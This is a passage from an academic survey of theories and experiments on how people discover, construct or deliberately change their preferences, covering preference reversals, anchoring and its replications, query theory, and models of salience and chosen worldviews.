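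Subjects with 20 rounds ahead of them had more to gain from experimenting early than subjects with 10, but they tried fewer items in the first round, which doesn't fit careful planning. The researchers have no explanation for this, though they found that the subjects with 20 rounds went on to learn faster.

Delaney and colleagues also counted choice reversals, in which a subject bought more of one item than of another after earlier doing the opposite. After the first five rounds, when subjects had few earlier choices to contradict, reversals became rarer as the game went on. The theory predicts that they should eventually disappear, but for subjects with the small budget and the more accurate guesses, the fitted rate was still about 21% in the last of 20 rounds. Carelessness probably explains some of these reversals. In 21% of all choices, subjects bought an item they had already tried when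 they knew another available item was better, usually by less than ten points.

The pessimism appeared as predicted. The starting guesses were accurate on average, with a mean error of −0.2 points. By the end, the mean error was −2.9 in the shorter game and −2.0 in the longer one. For fruits that subjects in the longer game never tried, it was −15.3. However, the researchers took the number on the screen to be the subject's belief. A subject who knew the guesses were unreliable might have suspected that a very low one was too low, but still not thought it worth her money to check.

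In the final round, subjects earned on average 90.7% of what they could have earned in the shorter game and 95.4% in the longer one. Delaney and colleagues take the remaining loss as confirmation that undiscovered preferences can keep causing people losses indefinitely. But untried fruit can't account for all of it, because subjects who failed to choose within a minute also earned nothing for that round. Across the whole experiment, subjects earned nothing in about 6% of rounds, and even a few such rounds at the end would make up a noticeable part of the 4.6% loss in the longer game. Better evidence is that 42% of subjects had still not tried every fruit that was worth more to them than bread by the end of the longer game.

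The experiment's main limitation is that the researchers set the values that subjects had to discover. Each fruit's value was a number in the software, so a subject could not come to like a fruit more by eating it, or like it less because she was in a bad mood. The researchers had good reasons to use imaginary goods, since real tastes differ from person to person, fade as people get full and are hard to observe. But the experiment only shows how people search when their values already exist and one purchase reveals them, and it can't show that real tastes are like that.

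Research on real tastes shows that people often misjudge what they will like. Delaney and colleagues cite work by Kahneman and Jackie Snell suggesting that people predict their enjoyment fairly well when an experience is familiar and immediate. They also cite a study by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler in which people failed to predict how their own tastes would change. But a wrong prediction, like the celeriac eater's, doesn't show whether the preference existed before the experience.

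### Inferring what to want from past choices

An agent can also learn what to choose without having any hidden values to find. *Learning What to Want* (Srivastava and Schrater, 2015) models an agent who remembers which options were available on past occasions and whether each was acceptable, but not how much she enjoyed them. The model does not require her to have thought an acceptable option better than the alternatives. She may have found a sandwich acceptable because it was the nearest one.

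When she faces a new set of options, o, she estimates how likely each option x is to be acceptable by averaging over the contexts c that she remembers:

R(x) = Σ p(r | x, c) p(x | c) p(c | o) / Σ p(x | c) p(c | o)

Here p(r | x, c) is the probability, based on her past experience, that x is acceptable in context c. The term p(x | c) is the probability that x is on offer in that context, and p(c | o) is how strongly the present options bring that context to mind. She gives more weight to contexts whose options overlap with the present ones, then picks the option with the highest R, which Srivastava and Schrater call desirability.

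They illustrate this with a thought experiment by the psychologist Duncan Luce. A diner orders salmon rather than steak, but switches to steak when he hears that the restaurant also serves frog legs. Suppose that he has found salmon acceptable 70% of the time and steak 30% in restaurants with short menus, and that the figures are reversed in restaurants that serve frog legs. When the menu has only salmon and steak, he thinks of the first kind of restaurant and orders salmon. If the frog legs make him 80% confident that he is in the second kind, the desirability of salmon falls to 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38 and that of steak rises to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62.

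No fixed ranking of salmon and steak fits both orders. Srivastava and Schrater prove that their agent will still behave as if she had an ordinary ranking if her preference between any two options is the same in every context, her preferences are transitive across contexts, and she has encountered each option in a pair without the other equally often. The last condition holds in many economics experiments, where subjects see all the options equally often, but it fails for someone who has rarely been able to afford one of them. A utility function would then summarize only some people's histories well.

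Srivastava and Schrater distinguish their model from theories in which each option has a stable value that people gradually discover as they see more options. If the diner has discovered a stable value, his preference should stay reversed when he is offered the original pair again. On their model, he should return to his original choice, and the reversal should be repeatable. They cite evidence from experiments and markets that such effects do recur. The frog legs would make a poor test, because the diner learned something about the kitchen from them. If he returned to the same restaurant, he could sensibly order steak even if nobody mentioned frog legs.

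Srivastava and Schrater's agent learns from experience, but she does not discover her preferences in Plott's sense, because she had no ranking to find before her experiences. An agent who discovers her preferences learns something different from a choice made for a bad reason. If Alice is discovering hers and orders celeriac only to please a friend, she still finds out how much she likes it. Srivastava and Schrater's agent may record the same order as a case in which celeriac was acceptable, which makes her more likely to order it again. Srivastava and Schrater say that someone who gives in to social pressure once will be more inclined to make the same choice later.

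Some people who think that choosing changes preferences cite a study of children and capuchin monkeys. The experimenters found three colours of sticker or sweet that each subject seemed to like equally. After a subject had picked, say, green over red, it tended to pick blue over red too, as if rejecting red had made it less desirable. But the economist Keith Chen pointed out that a hidden ranking could produce the same result. Suppose the subject slightly preferred some colours from the start. A choice of green over red then leaves three possible rankings: green, red, blue; green, blue, red; and blue, green, red. Blue beats red in two of the three, so if the rankings are equally likely, the subject should pick blue about two thirds of the time even if choosing changed nothing.

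In support of the model, Srivastava and Schrater also cite gambling experiments in which people preferred options that paid out often to options that paid more on average, as they would if they counted successes and ignored the amounts. However, the model cannot explain the Allais choices, because it assumes that people estimate probabilities accurately. Taken literally, it also implies that someone choosing her route to work for the 2,000th time consults 1,999 memories and finds the decision harder than a new one. In fact, habit makes the decision easier.

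The model also does little to explain what makes an option acceptable. Srivastava and Schrater mention that even an infant recognises an injection as unpleasant, and that people learn from parents and others what to accept in more complicated cases. If acceptability comes from a reaction like the infant's, the agent is partly discovering how her body responds to things. If it comes from whatever she happened to pick, her early choices helped create the preferences she later infers from them.

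## The view that preferences are constructed when people are asked to choose

People can say which of two options they prefer even when they have no settled ranking of them. Slovic and many other psychologists think this happens often, and that people construct their answers from whatever the question brings to mind. Their main evidence is that people rank the same options differently when researchers change the form of the question.

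### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had 173 male students choose between pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets paid almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94 per play. After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to play each one.

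The students chose the safer bet about half the time. In 83% of those cases, they then asked a higher price for the riskier bet they had turned down. When they chose the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one only 6% of the time.

Careless answers can't explain these reversals. Suppose each student has one true ranking of the two bets but sometimes misreports it, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. If p is the probability that a student truly prefers the safer bet, the frequencies Lichtenstein and Slovic observed imply that p(1 − p) = 0.295. But p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals either, because students who reversed had rated their original preferences as strongly as consistent students had.

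Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough. The $4 win on the safer bet is already close to a sensible price, but the $16 win on the riskier one is much too high, so a student who comes down only to $7 still asks for far more than the bet is worth on average. People have no such starting point when they choose between bets. In a second experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the possible wins affected only people's prices, and the size of the possible losses affected only their choices.

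In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for money. They went through all the choices and prices three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and 11 of them still reversed at least once. The experimenter then interviewed these 11 and tried to talk them out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after he showed them how he could exploit their answers. Someone who prices the riskier bet at $7 and the safer one at $3.80, but prefers to play the safer one, should be willing to buy the riskier bet for $7, swap it for the safer one, and sell that back for $3.80. She is then $3.20 poorer and has no bet. The other two understood this but refused to change anything, insisting that their answers reflected how they really felt.

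Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer and players who bet their own money. The 44 people who finished the game included seven casino dealers. When they chose the safer of two favourable bets, they priced the riskier one higher 81% of the time.

The casino game also included unfavourable bets, which players could pay to avoid. When players chose a bet with a small chance of a large loss over one with a likely small loss, 76% of the time they later offered more to avoid the bet they had chosen. This helps rule out the idea that players overpriced risky bets because they wanted to keep them for the excitement of playing them, since they would then have offered little to avoid the risky bet. They seem to have started from the large loss when setting a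 price, just as they started from the large win when the bet was favourable.

Economists were sceptical, including Charles Plott, who later proposed that people discover their preferences with practice. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. Slovic recounts that they listed thirteen possible faults in it, including that subjects might behave oddly around psychologists. They strengthened the incentives, let subjects say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted.

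### Procedure invariance

Procedure invariance is the requirement that a person's ranking of options should not depend on the method used to elicit it. Measurements of weight meet a similar requirement, since someone who compares two stones on a balance gets the same order as when she weighs each one on a scale. For prices, procedure invariance means that if she says a bet is worth $7 to her, she should choose any larger sum over the bet, and the bet over any smaller sum.

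If the reversing student's answers satisfied this condition, the safer bet would be exactly as good to her as $3.80, and the riskier one exactly as good as $7. She prefers the safer bet, so she would have to prefer $3.80 to $7. Since nobody does, either her preferences are circular or her prices don't match her choices.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested whether preference reversals come from circular preferences or from a failure of procedure invariance, the principle that people should rank bets the same way whether they choose between them or price them. They offered people a choice between each bet and a sum of money that lay between their two prices. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but prices it at $3.80 and the riskier bet at $7, and the sum is $5. If she takes the $5 over the riskier bet, she overpriced that bet. If she takes the safer bet over the $5, she underpriced it. Her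 preferences are circular only if she takes the riskier bet over the $5 and the $5 over the safer bet. Only 10% of the reversals were circular. In the other 90%, procedure invariance failed, mostly because people had overpriced the riskier bet.

This result is weaker evidence against a stored ranking than it may seem. Most people who reversed made consistent choices when they compared the bets and the money directly, so they could have had a single ranking that they expressed accurately except when setting prices. Other results support the view that pricing in money distorts the answer. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of cash, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also appeared without gambling. Most people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, but most also put a higher immediate cash value on the $2,500.

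Choosing can distort answers too. Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When asked to choose, 67% of people picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% of them would have picked the programme that saved more lives. Slovic suggests that people who have to choose look for a good reason, such as "it saves more lives", whereas people who fill in a number have to think about how much money a life is worth. Neither answer is obviously the true one.

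Thoma's rule for describing options would make these answers consistent, but economists then couldn't use the prices people name to predict what they will choose. Predicting choices is a large part of what a utility function is for.

### Coherent arbitrariness

In preference reversals, people at least respond to features of the bets. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) whether a number unrelated to a good could affect what people would pay for it.

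"Coherent Arbitrariness" (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports an experiment in which 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of her social security number into a price and said whether she would buy each product for that much. She then stated the most she would pay for each. The purchases were real, and the price was drawn at random so that she did best by answering honestly. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $55.64 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16.09. But more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

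Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. In their account, a person starts with a range of acceptable prices, perhaps $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine. If someone asks whether she would pay $25, the range doesn't determine her answer, and she may say yes for no particular reason. She then remembers that answer and makes later ones fit it, reasoning that if an ordinary bottle is worth at least $25, a rare one must be worth more. An economist who saw only her later choices would find them orderly and might conclude that she had known her values all along.

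The students may not have known what keyboards cost, so the next experiments used something with no market price. People listened to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones. Some were then asked whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. People first asked about 50 cents wanted 59.6 cents on average, and those first asked about 10 cents wanted 39.8. Both groups wanted more for longer sounds, and the gap between them did not shrink over nine rounds.

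The order of the questions also mattered when the sounds were ten times as long. People who priced the 600-second sound first asked for an average of $5.16, while those who priced it last, after two shorter sounds, asked for $7.15. For the 100-second sound, the averages were $3.78 when it came first and $2.01 when it came last. People seem to have picked a first price without much regard to the length of the sound, then asked for more for longer sounds and less for shorter ones.

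People's dislike of the sound was more stable than the prices they named. After naming prices, they ranked the sound against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. The starting number did not detectably affect this ranking, which suggests that people knew roughly how unpleasant the sound was but had no settled rate for exchanging unpleasantness for money. This can't be the whole explanation, because Ariely and colleagues also found anchoring effects in a further experiment where people traded one unpleasant experience for another without money.

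### How much of the effect survives replication

Later researchers have mostly found smaller effects. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis ran similar experiments with students in a Los Angeles laboratory, using computer-generated random numbers. In the original study, the correlations between the number and the price a student would pay ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. When Fudenberg and colleagues asked for selling prices, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, and only one of the six was statistically significant. When they asked for buying prices, all six were close to zero. They found no anchoring for lotteries.

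Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the first experiment with the unpleasant sound as closely as they could, with 116 students in Bologna. Those who started with 50 cents asked for 29% more than those who started with 10 cents, compared with 50% more in the original. The difference was 0.26 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.71. Maniadis and colleagues estimated the original difference at about 0.94 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.38.

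In the Data Colada blog post *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) objected that these results were entirely consistent with the original and that it was wrong to call them a failure to replicate. The two intervals do overlap, but the Bologna interval also includes zero. The Bologna estimate also depends on capping prices above a dollar, as Ariely and colleagues had done. Without the cap, the two groups' averages are almost equal. The original estimate has problems too, because the data are lost and one of the published test statistics implies more subjects than the two groups are likely to have contained.

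In 2021, Lunzheng Li, Zacharias Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides pooled the studies of anchoring in buying and selling prices. They found a moderate effect on average, smaller than in the 2003 experiments, with a lot of variation between studies. So an irrelevant number probably moves people's valuations in some settings, but it rarely triples them. If it moves a price by a quarter or so, something else must account for most of that price. That could be a value the person already had or a memory of what such things cost in shops.

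### Query theory

In 2007, Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed query theory, an account of how people get from a question to an answer. They wanted to explain the endowment effect, in which people usually ask more to give up an object than they would pay to get it.

According to the theory, someone who has to value a mug asks herself questions one at a time, such as "Why would I want this?" and "Why would I not want it?" She answers the first most fully, partly because her attention flags and partly because the reasons she has just recalled make it harder to think of opposing ones. An owner thinking of selling begins with the reasons to keep the mug, while a buyer begins with the reasons to keep her money.

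Suppose a woman knows four reasons for having the mug and four against, and they are the same whether she is selling or buying. She starts from $5, adds 50 cents for each reason in favour that comes to mind, and subtracts 50 cents for each reason against. As a seller, she thinks of all four reasons in favour and then only two of those against, so she values the mug at 5 + 2 − 1 = $6. As a buyer, she thinks of all four reasons against and only two in favour, so she values it at $4.

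Johnson and his colleagues tested this by having people write down their thoughts as they decided on a price. They scored the order of the thoughts from 1, when every point in the object's favour came first, to −1, when every point against it came first. Sellers and buyers both tended to begin with the good points, but sellers did so more, averaging 0.62 compared with 0.26 for buyers.

The researchers also told some people which question to answer first. When sellers began with the drawbacks and buyers with the attractions, the gap between their prices shrank or disappeared. This is hard to explain if people settle on a price first and then write down thoughts to justify it. The lists alone would be weak evidence because they could be justifications of this kind.

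On this account, the woman has stored reasons but not a price. Her reasons may be old and stable, and she could discover some of them by reflecting, but the price doesn't exist until she has gone through them in some order. A defender of discovered preferences could say that her true value is the one she would reach if she recalled everything, which is $5 in the example. That works if her reasons come with fixed weights, but if she also has to decide how much each reason counts, even perfect recall may not lead to a single price.

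### Whether choosing changes what people like

Making a choice may change what a person likes. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested this by having people rate a set of objects, choose between two they rated about equally, and rate all the objects again. People typically rate the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower.

Keith Chen, who had argued that a hidden ranking could explain monkeys' choices, extended his criticism to these experiments in 2010 with the psychologist Jane Risen. A woman might rate two posters 5 out of 10 because her ratings are imprecise, when she really likes one at 6 and the other at 4. When she has to choose, she looks harder and takes the one she prefers. If she then rates them accurately, her ratings will be two points apart, although her liking for each poster never changed. Her choice showed which poster she already preferred, but the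 researchers mistook the gap in her ratings for an effect of choosing.

To correct for this, researchers can have a second group rate the posters twice before choosing. Choosing can't have affected this group's ratings, so any gap between its ratings of the posters it later chooses and rejects must come from preferences people already had. If the gap is 2 points in this group and 2.6 in the group that chose between the two ratings, only the extra 0.6 is evidence that choosing changed anything.

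Another solution is to use choices that can't reveal a preference. In 2010, Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan asked people to choose between holiday destinations whose names had supposedly flashed up too fast to read, though the screen had shown only meaningless symbols. People later gave higher ratings than before to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not to those a computer had chosen for them. In the same year, Louisa Egan, Paul Bloom and Laurie Santos gave children and capuchins blind choices and found that they still turned against what they had rejected. In 2021, Maya Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman pooled experiments that avoided Chen and Risen's problem and concluded that choosing does change preferences.

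Chen and Risen were right that the older experiments couldn't show that choosing changes preferences, but the effect seems to be real. People may still have had preferences before they chose. Someone can start out slightly preferring Greece to Thailand and prefer it more once she has picked it.

### The case for inherent preferences

The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson, who had helped establish that people construct preferences, argued in 2008 that the idea had been taken too far. He thought people also have inherent preferences, which he defined as stable components or dispositions that exist in a person before anyone tests for them. One of his examples was a pillow that he liked at once. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, set out his case and largely agree with it.

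A psychologist who wants to show that context affects preferences will pick options that people find hard to compare, change the context, and measure the effect straight away. Such an experiment can show that people construct some preferences, but not how often they do so. Few researchers had checked whether the effects last, or whether people's preferences are steadier when they use a product than when they choose it.

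Kivetz and colleagues add that many context effects depend on preferences people already have. For example, shoppers become more likely to pick a laptop if the shop also stocks one that is worse in every way. This can only work on shoppers who already prefer faster and cheaper laptops to slower and more expensive ones. But they lack a firm view of how much money extra speed is worth. Similarly, nearly all the business students knew which wine was better but not what either was worth to them.

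One way to combine the two views is a formula that Tversky and Simonson proposed in 1993:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θg(x, S)

Here v(x) is the value of option x in any context, g(x, S) is what the set of options S adds to it, and θ is the weight of the context. Suppose v is 5 for one laptop and 5.5 for another, and stocking the inferior model adds 1 to g for the first. If θ is 0.3, the first laptop rises only to 5.3 and the shopper still buys the second. If θ is 1, it rises to 6 and she buys the first instead. So she can have stable values and still construct her preference between the laptops, to a greater or lesser degree.

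Like consumption capital, g explains little unless something independent limits the values it can take. Kivetz and colleagues concede that it is hard to test whether an inherent or a constructed preference produced a particular choice. For example, Simonson may have had a long-standing disposition to like that sort of pillow, or something about the shop may have made it appealing.

Constructed preferences can also become stable. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, suggest that people construct their preferences when they are new to a type of product and later behave more as economists assume. For example, a man buying his first pushchair may notice that some are heavier than others without knowing which is better. After pushing a heavy one for two years, he knows that he wants a light one.

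One experiment tested which kinds of experience help preferences settle by giving 84 students different kinds of practice with annoying sounds. Each sound had a loudness, a length and a payment. One group only read descriptions of the sounds, and a second also listened to them. A third chose between pairs in which one sound was obviously better because it paid more and was otherwise identical. A fourth faced trade-offs, such as a louder sound that paid more. All the students then compared ten new sounds in every possible pair. Preferences settled fastest among those who had faced trade-offs.

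Listening to the sounds should have taught the students most of what they needed to know about how much they disliked them. Making difficult choices had an extra benefit, which suggests that the students also had to work out how much noise to put up with for how much money. They may have been finding an exchange rate they already had or settling on a new one, and their preferences would have become stable in either case.

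### Whether markets reveal values or shape them

Markets offer a way to separate the two, because people in them see prices as they practise. Slovic reports that economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. One of these experiments was an early version of the one in Grether and Cox (1996), *The preference reversal phenomenon*. Collins and James (2015) describe its result more cautiously, saying that reversals became less frequent.

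Plott's hypothesis predicts that anomalies will fade like this as people find out what they want. But penalties can make people consistent without helping them discover anything. The student who loses $3.20 each time round can protect herself by lowering her price for the riskier bet, raising her price for the safer one, or changing her choice. Any of these can stop the losses, and the penalty gives her no reason to pick the one that matches a value she already had.

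In 2003, Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden proposed another explanation, the shaping hypothesis, in which people who are unsure how much they value something take the market price as a cue and adjust their valuations towards it. They had people buy and sell lotteries in repeated auctions. The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, as Plott would expect, but people also adjusted their bids towards the previous round's price. Tufano later found a similar drift. According to Ariely and colleagues, the bidders in Grether and Cox's experiment responded to market prices too, so shaping may partly explain even the disappearance of preference reversals.

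A narrowing gap between buyers' and sellers' prices is consistent with both hypotheses. If buyers start at $4, sellers start at $8 and everyone ends up at $6, they may all have discovered that the mug is worth $6 to them, or they may all have followed a market price of $6. To tell which happened, experimenters need to expose similar people to different prices for the same thing.

They could do this without misleading anyone by changing the number of mugs on sale. Suppose seven bidders value a mug at $2, $3, $4, $5, $6, $7 and $8, and each winner pays the highest losing bid. If everyone bids her own value, the price is $7 when one mug is on sale and $5 when three are. Nobody can gain by bidding anything else in either auction, so a bidder who is discovering that a mug is worth $4 to her should end up bidding $4 in both. If the price is shaping her bids, they should drift towards $7 in the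 first auction and $5 in the second.

Ariely and colleagues ran something close to this test with their unpleasant sound. Groups of six to eight students bid for the chance to be paid to listen. The three lowest bidders heard the sound, and each received the fourth-lowest bid. Before bidding, some groups had considered hearing it for 10 cents and others for a dollar. Over nine rounds, bids within a group generally drew closer together, but the two sets of groups stayed far apart. Listeners earned an average of 8 cents a sound in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the dollar groups. An economist who watched only one group would have seen bids converge, as they should if people were discovering their values.

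This is evidence for shaping, but the experiment had only 53 students in eight groups, and it relied on a kind of anchoring that has since looked weaker. A defender of discovery could also argue that the students copied each other's bids because they didn't understand the auction.

Experimenters could answer this complaint by waiting until the bids settled and then privately offering each person a choice between the mug and various sums of money, without showing any price. If people from the high-priced auction still turned down larger sums to get the mug than people from the low-priced one did, the market would have changed how much they valued a mug, whereas if both groups chose alike, it would have changed only how they bid.

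## The view that agents can choose or reason their way to new preferences

If a market price changes how much a bidder values a mug, she doesn't intend the change and probably doesn't notice it. Other changes of preference are deliberate. An employer who realises that she has been marking down Black applicants may decide to ignore race in future, and she will then rank some candidates differently.

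Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2020), in *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*, call a preference change deliberate if the person is aware of what triggered it and considers her new behaviour better than her old. The business students who offered more for a keyboard after seeing a high number probably met neither condition. Few of them would have known that the number affected them, and nobody would call seeing it a good reason to pay more.

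A person can deliberately change her preferences without changing her underlying ends. If the employer always cared about treating people fairly and has only now noticed that she wasn't, Hume could say that her ends haven't changed. Theorists of deliberate change disagree about how much of her outlook a person can deliberately alter, and about what she has to take as given while doing so.

### Which properties a person attends to

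In Dietrich and List's account, every option has many properties, but only some of them motivate a person at a given time. They call these properties salient, and the set of them her motivational state. She also has a weighing relation, which ranks sets of properties. Between two options, she prefers the one whose set of salient properties ranks higher.

Their example has four cakes, one for each combination of sweet or plain and healthy or unhealthy. Only sweetness and healthiness can ever matter to the person choosing. Her weighing relation puts the two together first, then healthiness alone, then sweetness alone, then neither. Her ranking of the cakes depends on which properties are salient:

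| Salient properties | Ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and healthiness | Sweet healthy, then plain healthy, then sweet unhealthy, then plain unhealthy |
| Sweetness only | The two sweet cakes tie, ahead of the two plain ones |
| Healthiness only | The two healthy cakes tie, ahead of the two unhealthy ones |
| Neither | All four tie |

Suppose the shop has only a plain healthy cake and a sweet unhealthy one. She buys the healthy cake if she is thinking about both health and sweetness, and the sweet one if she is thinking only about sweetness. She can switch between them without learning anything new about either cake.

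Dietrich and List show that preferences have this structure if they meet two conditions. She must be indifferent between options with the same salient properties, and her preference between two options must not change when a property that neither of them has becomes salient. (The proof also assumes that if two motivational states are possible for her, so is the state containing only the properties they share.)

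Like consumption capital, salience explains little without some independent restriction. Dietrich and List reply that even a loose restriction makes the model testable. For example, if at most three properties can be salient at once, a person can sort options into no more than 2³ = 8 levels, so someone who sorted them into nine would refute the model. Specifying which circumstances make which properties salient would allow a more useful test.

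In the model, other people can influence what is salient to a person, as when a baker makes sweetness salient by putting the sweet cakes in the window. People can also manage what becomes salient to them. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, a man fighting an alcohol addiction stays out of a bar because he expects that the wine inside would tempt him to drink. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) treats salient properties as a person's motivating reasons, so she can change her preferences by deliberating about those reasons.

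Boissonnet and colleagues add a ranking of the sets of properties the employer might act on, which they call a meta-preference. When she becomes aware that race has been affecting her decisions, she uses this ranking to decide whether race should continue to count. Her weighing of properties never changes, so she can only start or stop counting a property. Even so, two employers who weigh properties the same way and have the same meta-preference can end up hiring differently if they become aware of the same properties in a different order.

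### Whether the weighing relation is a fixed utility function

The weighing relation looks a lot like a utility function. We could give 3 to a cake that she sees as sweet and healthy, 2 to one she sees only as healthy, 1 to one she sees only as sweet, and 0 to the rest. These numbers never change, and they predict her choice in all four motivational states.

Dietrich and List accept that their model can be read this way. On this reading, she has stable preferences over cakes as she perceives them, and only her perception changes. They treat the choice between the two descriptions as a question for psychology. But they deny that such changes are generally just a matter of gaining information, as it was for the celeriac eater who found out that celeriac was sweet. Someone who has learned that a cake is unhealthy does not unlearn it each time she stops thinking about her health. And if going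 into the bar could only give the man outside more information, he would have no reason to stay away.

Strohmaier and Messerli object in *Preference Change* (2024) that people's weighing relations can change too. Their example is a student who dislikes mathematics, but the same point applies to the cakes. Suppose a man's weighing relation ranks sweetness alone below having neither sweetness nor healthiness, and he is offered two unhealthy cakes, one sweet and one plain. He prefers the plain one if sweetness is salient and is indifferent if it isn't. No change in what he attends to would make him prefer the sweet one. If he later develops a sweet tooth, his weighing relation must have changed, and the model doesn't explain how. Dietrich and List therefore explain preferences over cakes by assuming a ranking of properties, and they leave the origin of that ranking open.

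Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, complains that Dietrich and List also give no informative account of what makes a property salient. Suppose a woman prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee is in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A theorist who took redness to be the salient property would predict her choice correctly but be wrong about her reason. Schwarz considers defining the salient properties as those that are her reasons for the preference, but then the model can't also be used to explain what reasons are. We could rule out redness by swapping the cups, but this method wouldn't separate properties that always occur together.

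Schwarz also points out that some reasons are not properties of this kind. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but most people don't care about rain for its own sake. They care about staying dry, and rain is evidence that they will need an umbrella to do so. Much of what people call thinking through their reasons is like this, and it changes only their derived preferences.

### Choosing a worldview

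In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) model people as choosing how much they will value things. A person's worldview gives a value to each activity. In every period, she picks an activity and the worldview she will hold in the next period. She can mix worldviews, valuing each activity at the weighted average of the values they give it.

She makes these choices to maximise

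V = U(α₀, x₀) + Σ δᵏ[(1 − λ)U(αₖ, xₖ) + λU(α₀, xₖ)]

where the sum runs over all future periods k. Here α₀ is her present worldview, αₖ is the one she will hold k periods from now, and xₖ is what she will be doing then. The discount factor δ gives less weight to later periods. She judges each future activity partly by the worldview she will have at the time and partly by the one she has now, and λ is the weight on the present one. Bernheim and colleagues call the trait behind this weight mindset flexibility. A person with a low λ is flexible, and one with a λ close to 1 judges her whole future by her present standards.

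Suppose a lawyer can spend her evenings working late or playing music, and can hold an ambitious or an artistic worldview:

| Worldview | Working late | Playing music |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 6 | 2 |
| Artistic | 1 | 10 |

She is now entirely ambitious. If she stays that way, she will work late, and each evening will be worth 6. If she becomes artistic, she will play music, and each evening will be worth 10 by her new standards but only 2 by her present ones. With a weight of λ on her present standards, each evening of music counts as (1 − λ) × 10 + λ × 2 = 10 − 8λ. If λ is 0.25, this is 8, so she becomes artistic. If λ is 0.75, it is 4, so she remains ambitious, although she knows she would be more satisfied as an artist.

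Now suppose λ is 0.75 but she starts out 70% ambitious and 30% artistic. She values working late at 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5 and music at 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4, so she works tonight. But a future evening as a full artist is worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4.4 = 5.8 to her, compared with about 4.9 if she becomes fully ambitious and 4.5 if she stays as she is. She therefore decides to become an artist while she still slightly prefers working late.

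Bernheim and colleagues show that the change can be gradual when one worldview makes everything more enjoyable. Suppose an artist would value working late at 9 instead of 1, λ is 0.5 and δ is 0.9. The lawyer again starts fully ambitious. She would most like to become 80% artistic and stay there, because she would still be willing to work late and would enjoy it much more. But she can't bind her later self, who would by then be artistic enough to choose to become fully artistic and give up working late. Since she foresees this, she moves in smaller steps, from 100% ambitious to about 73%, then 52%, 20% and zero, which delays the full change but doesn't prevent it.

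With two worldviews and two activities, people in this model always end up with a pure worldview, either immediately or gradually. Bernheim and colleagues conjectured that inflexible people would also do so in more complicated cases. Liu (2026), in *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences*, proves that they can stay mixed. Suppose that under each of two worldviews, its own favourite activity is worth 1, the other's favourite is worth −3, and a compromise activity is worth 0. Someone evenly split values each favourite at −1, so she chooses the compromise. Converting to either side would be worth (1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (−1) = 1 − 2λ. If λ is above 0.5, this is less than the compromise's value of 0, so she stays mixed for good. This result requires the compromise to have exactly the same value under both worldviews. If those values differ even slightly, and the values of the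 remaining activities also differ, Liu shows that she eventually adopts a pure worldview in any equilibrium of the model, although she may keep choosing the compromise for a very long time.

The model also relies on comparing levels of utility across worldviews, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern procedure provides no basis for such comparisons. Suppose we add 5 to both of the ambitious worldview's values, making them 11 and 7. An ambitious lawyer would choose between work and music as before, so on the standard theory the two sets of numbers represent the same preferences. But staying ambitious is now worth 11 an evening, and becoming an artist can't be worth more than 10, so she never converts, however flexible she is. Liu therefore treats the levels of utility under different worldviews as a substantive part of the model.

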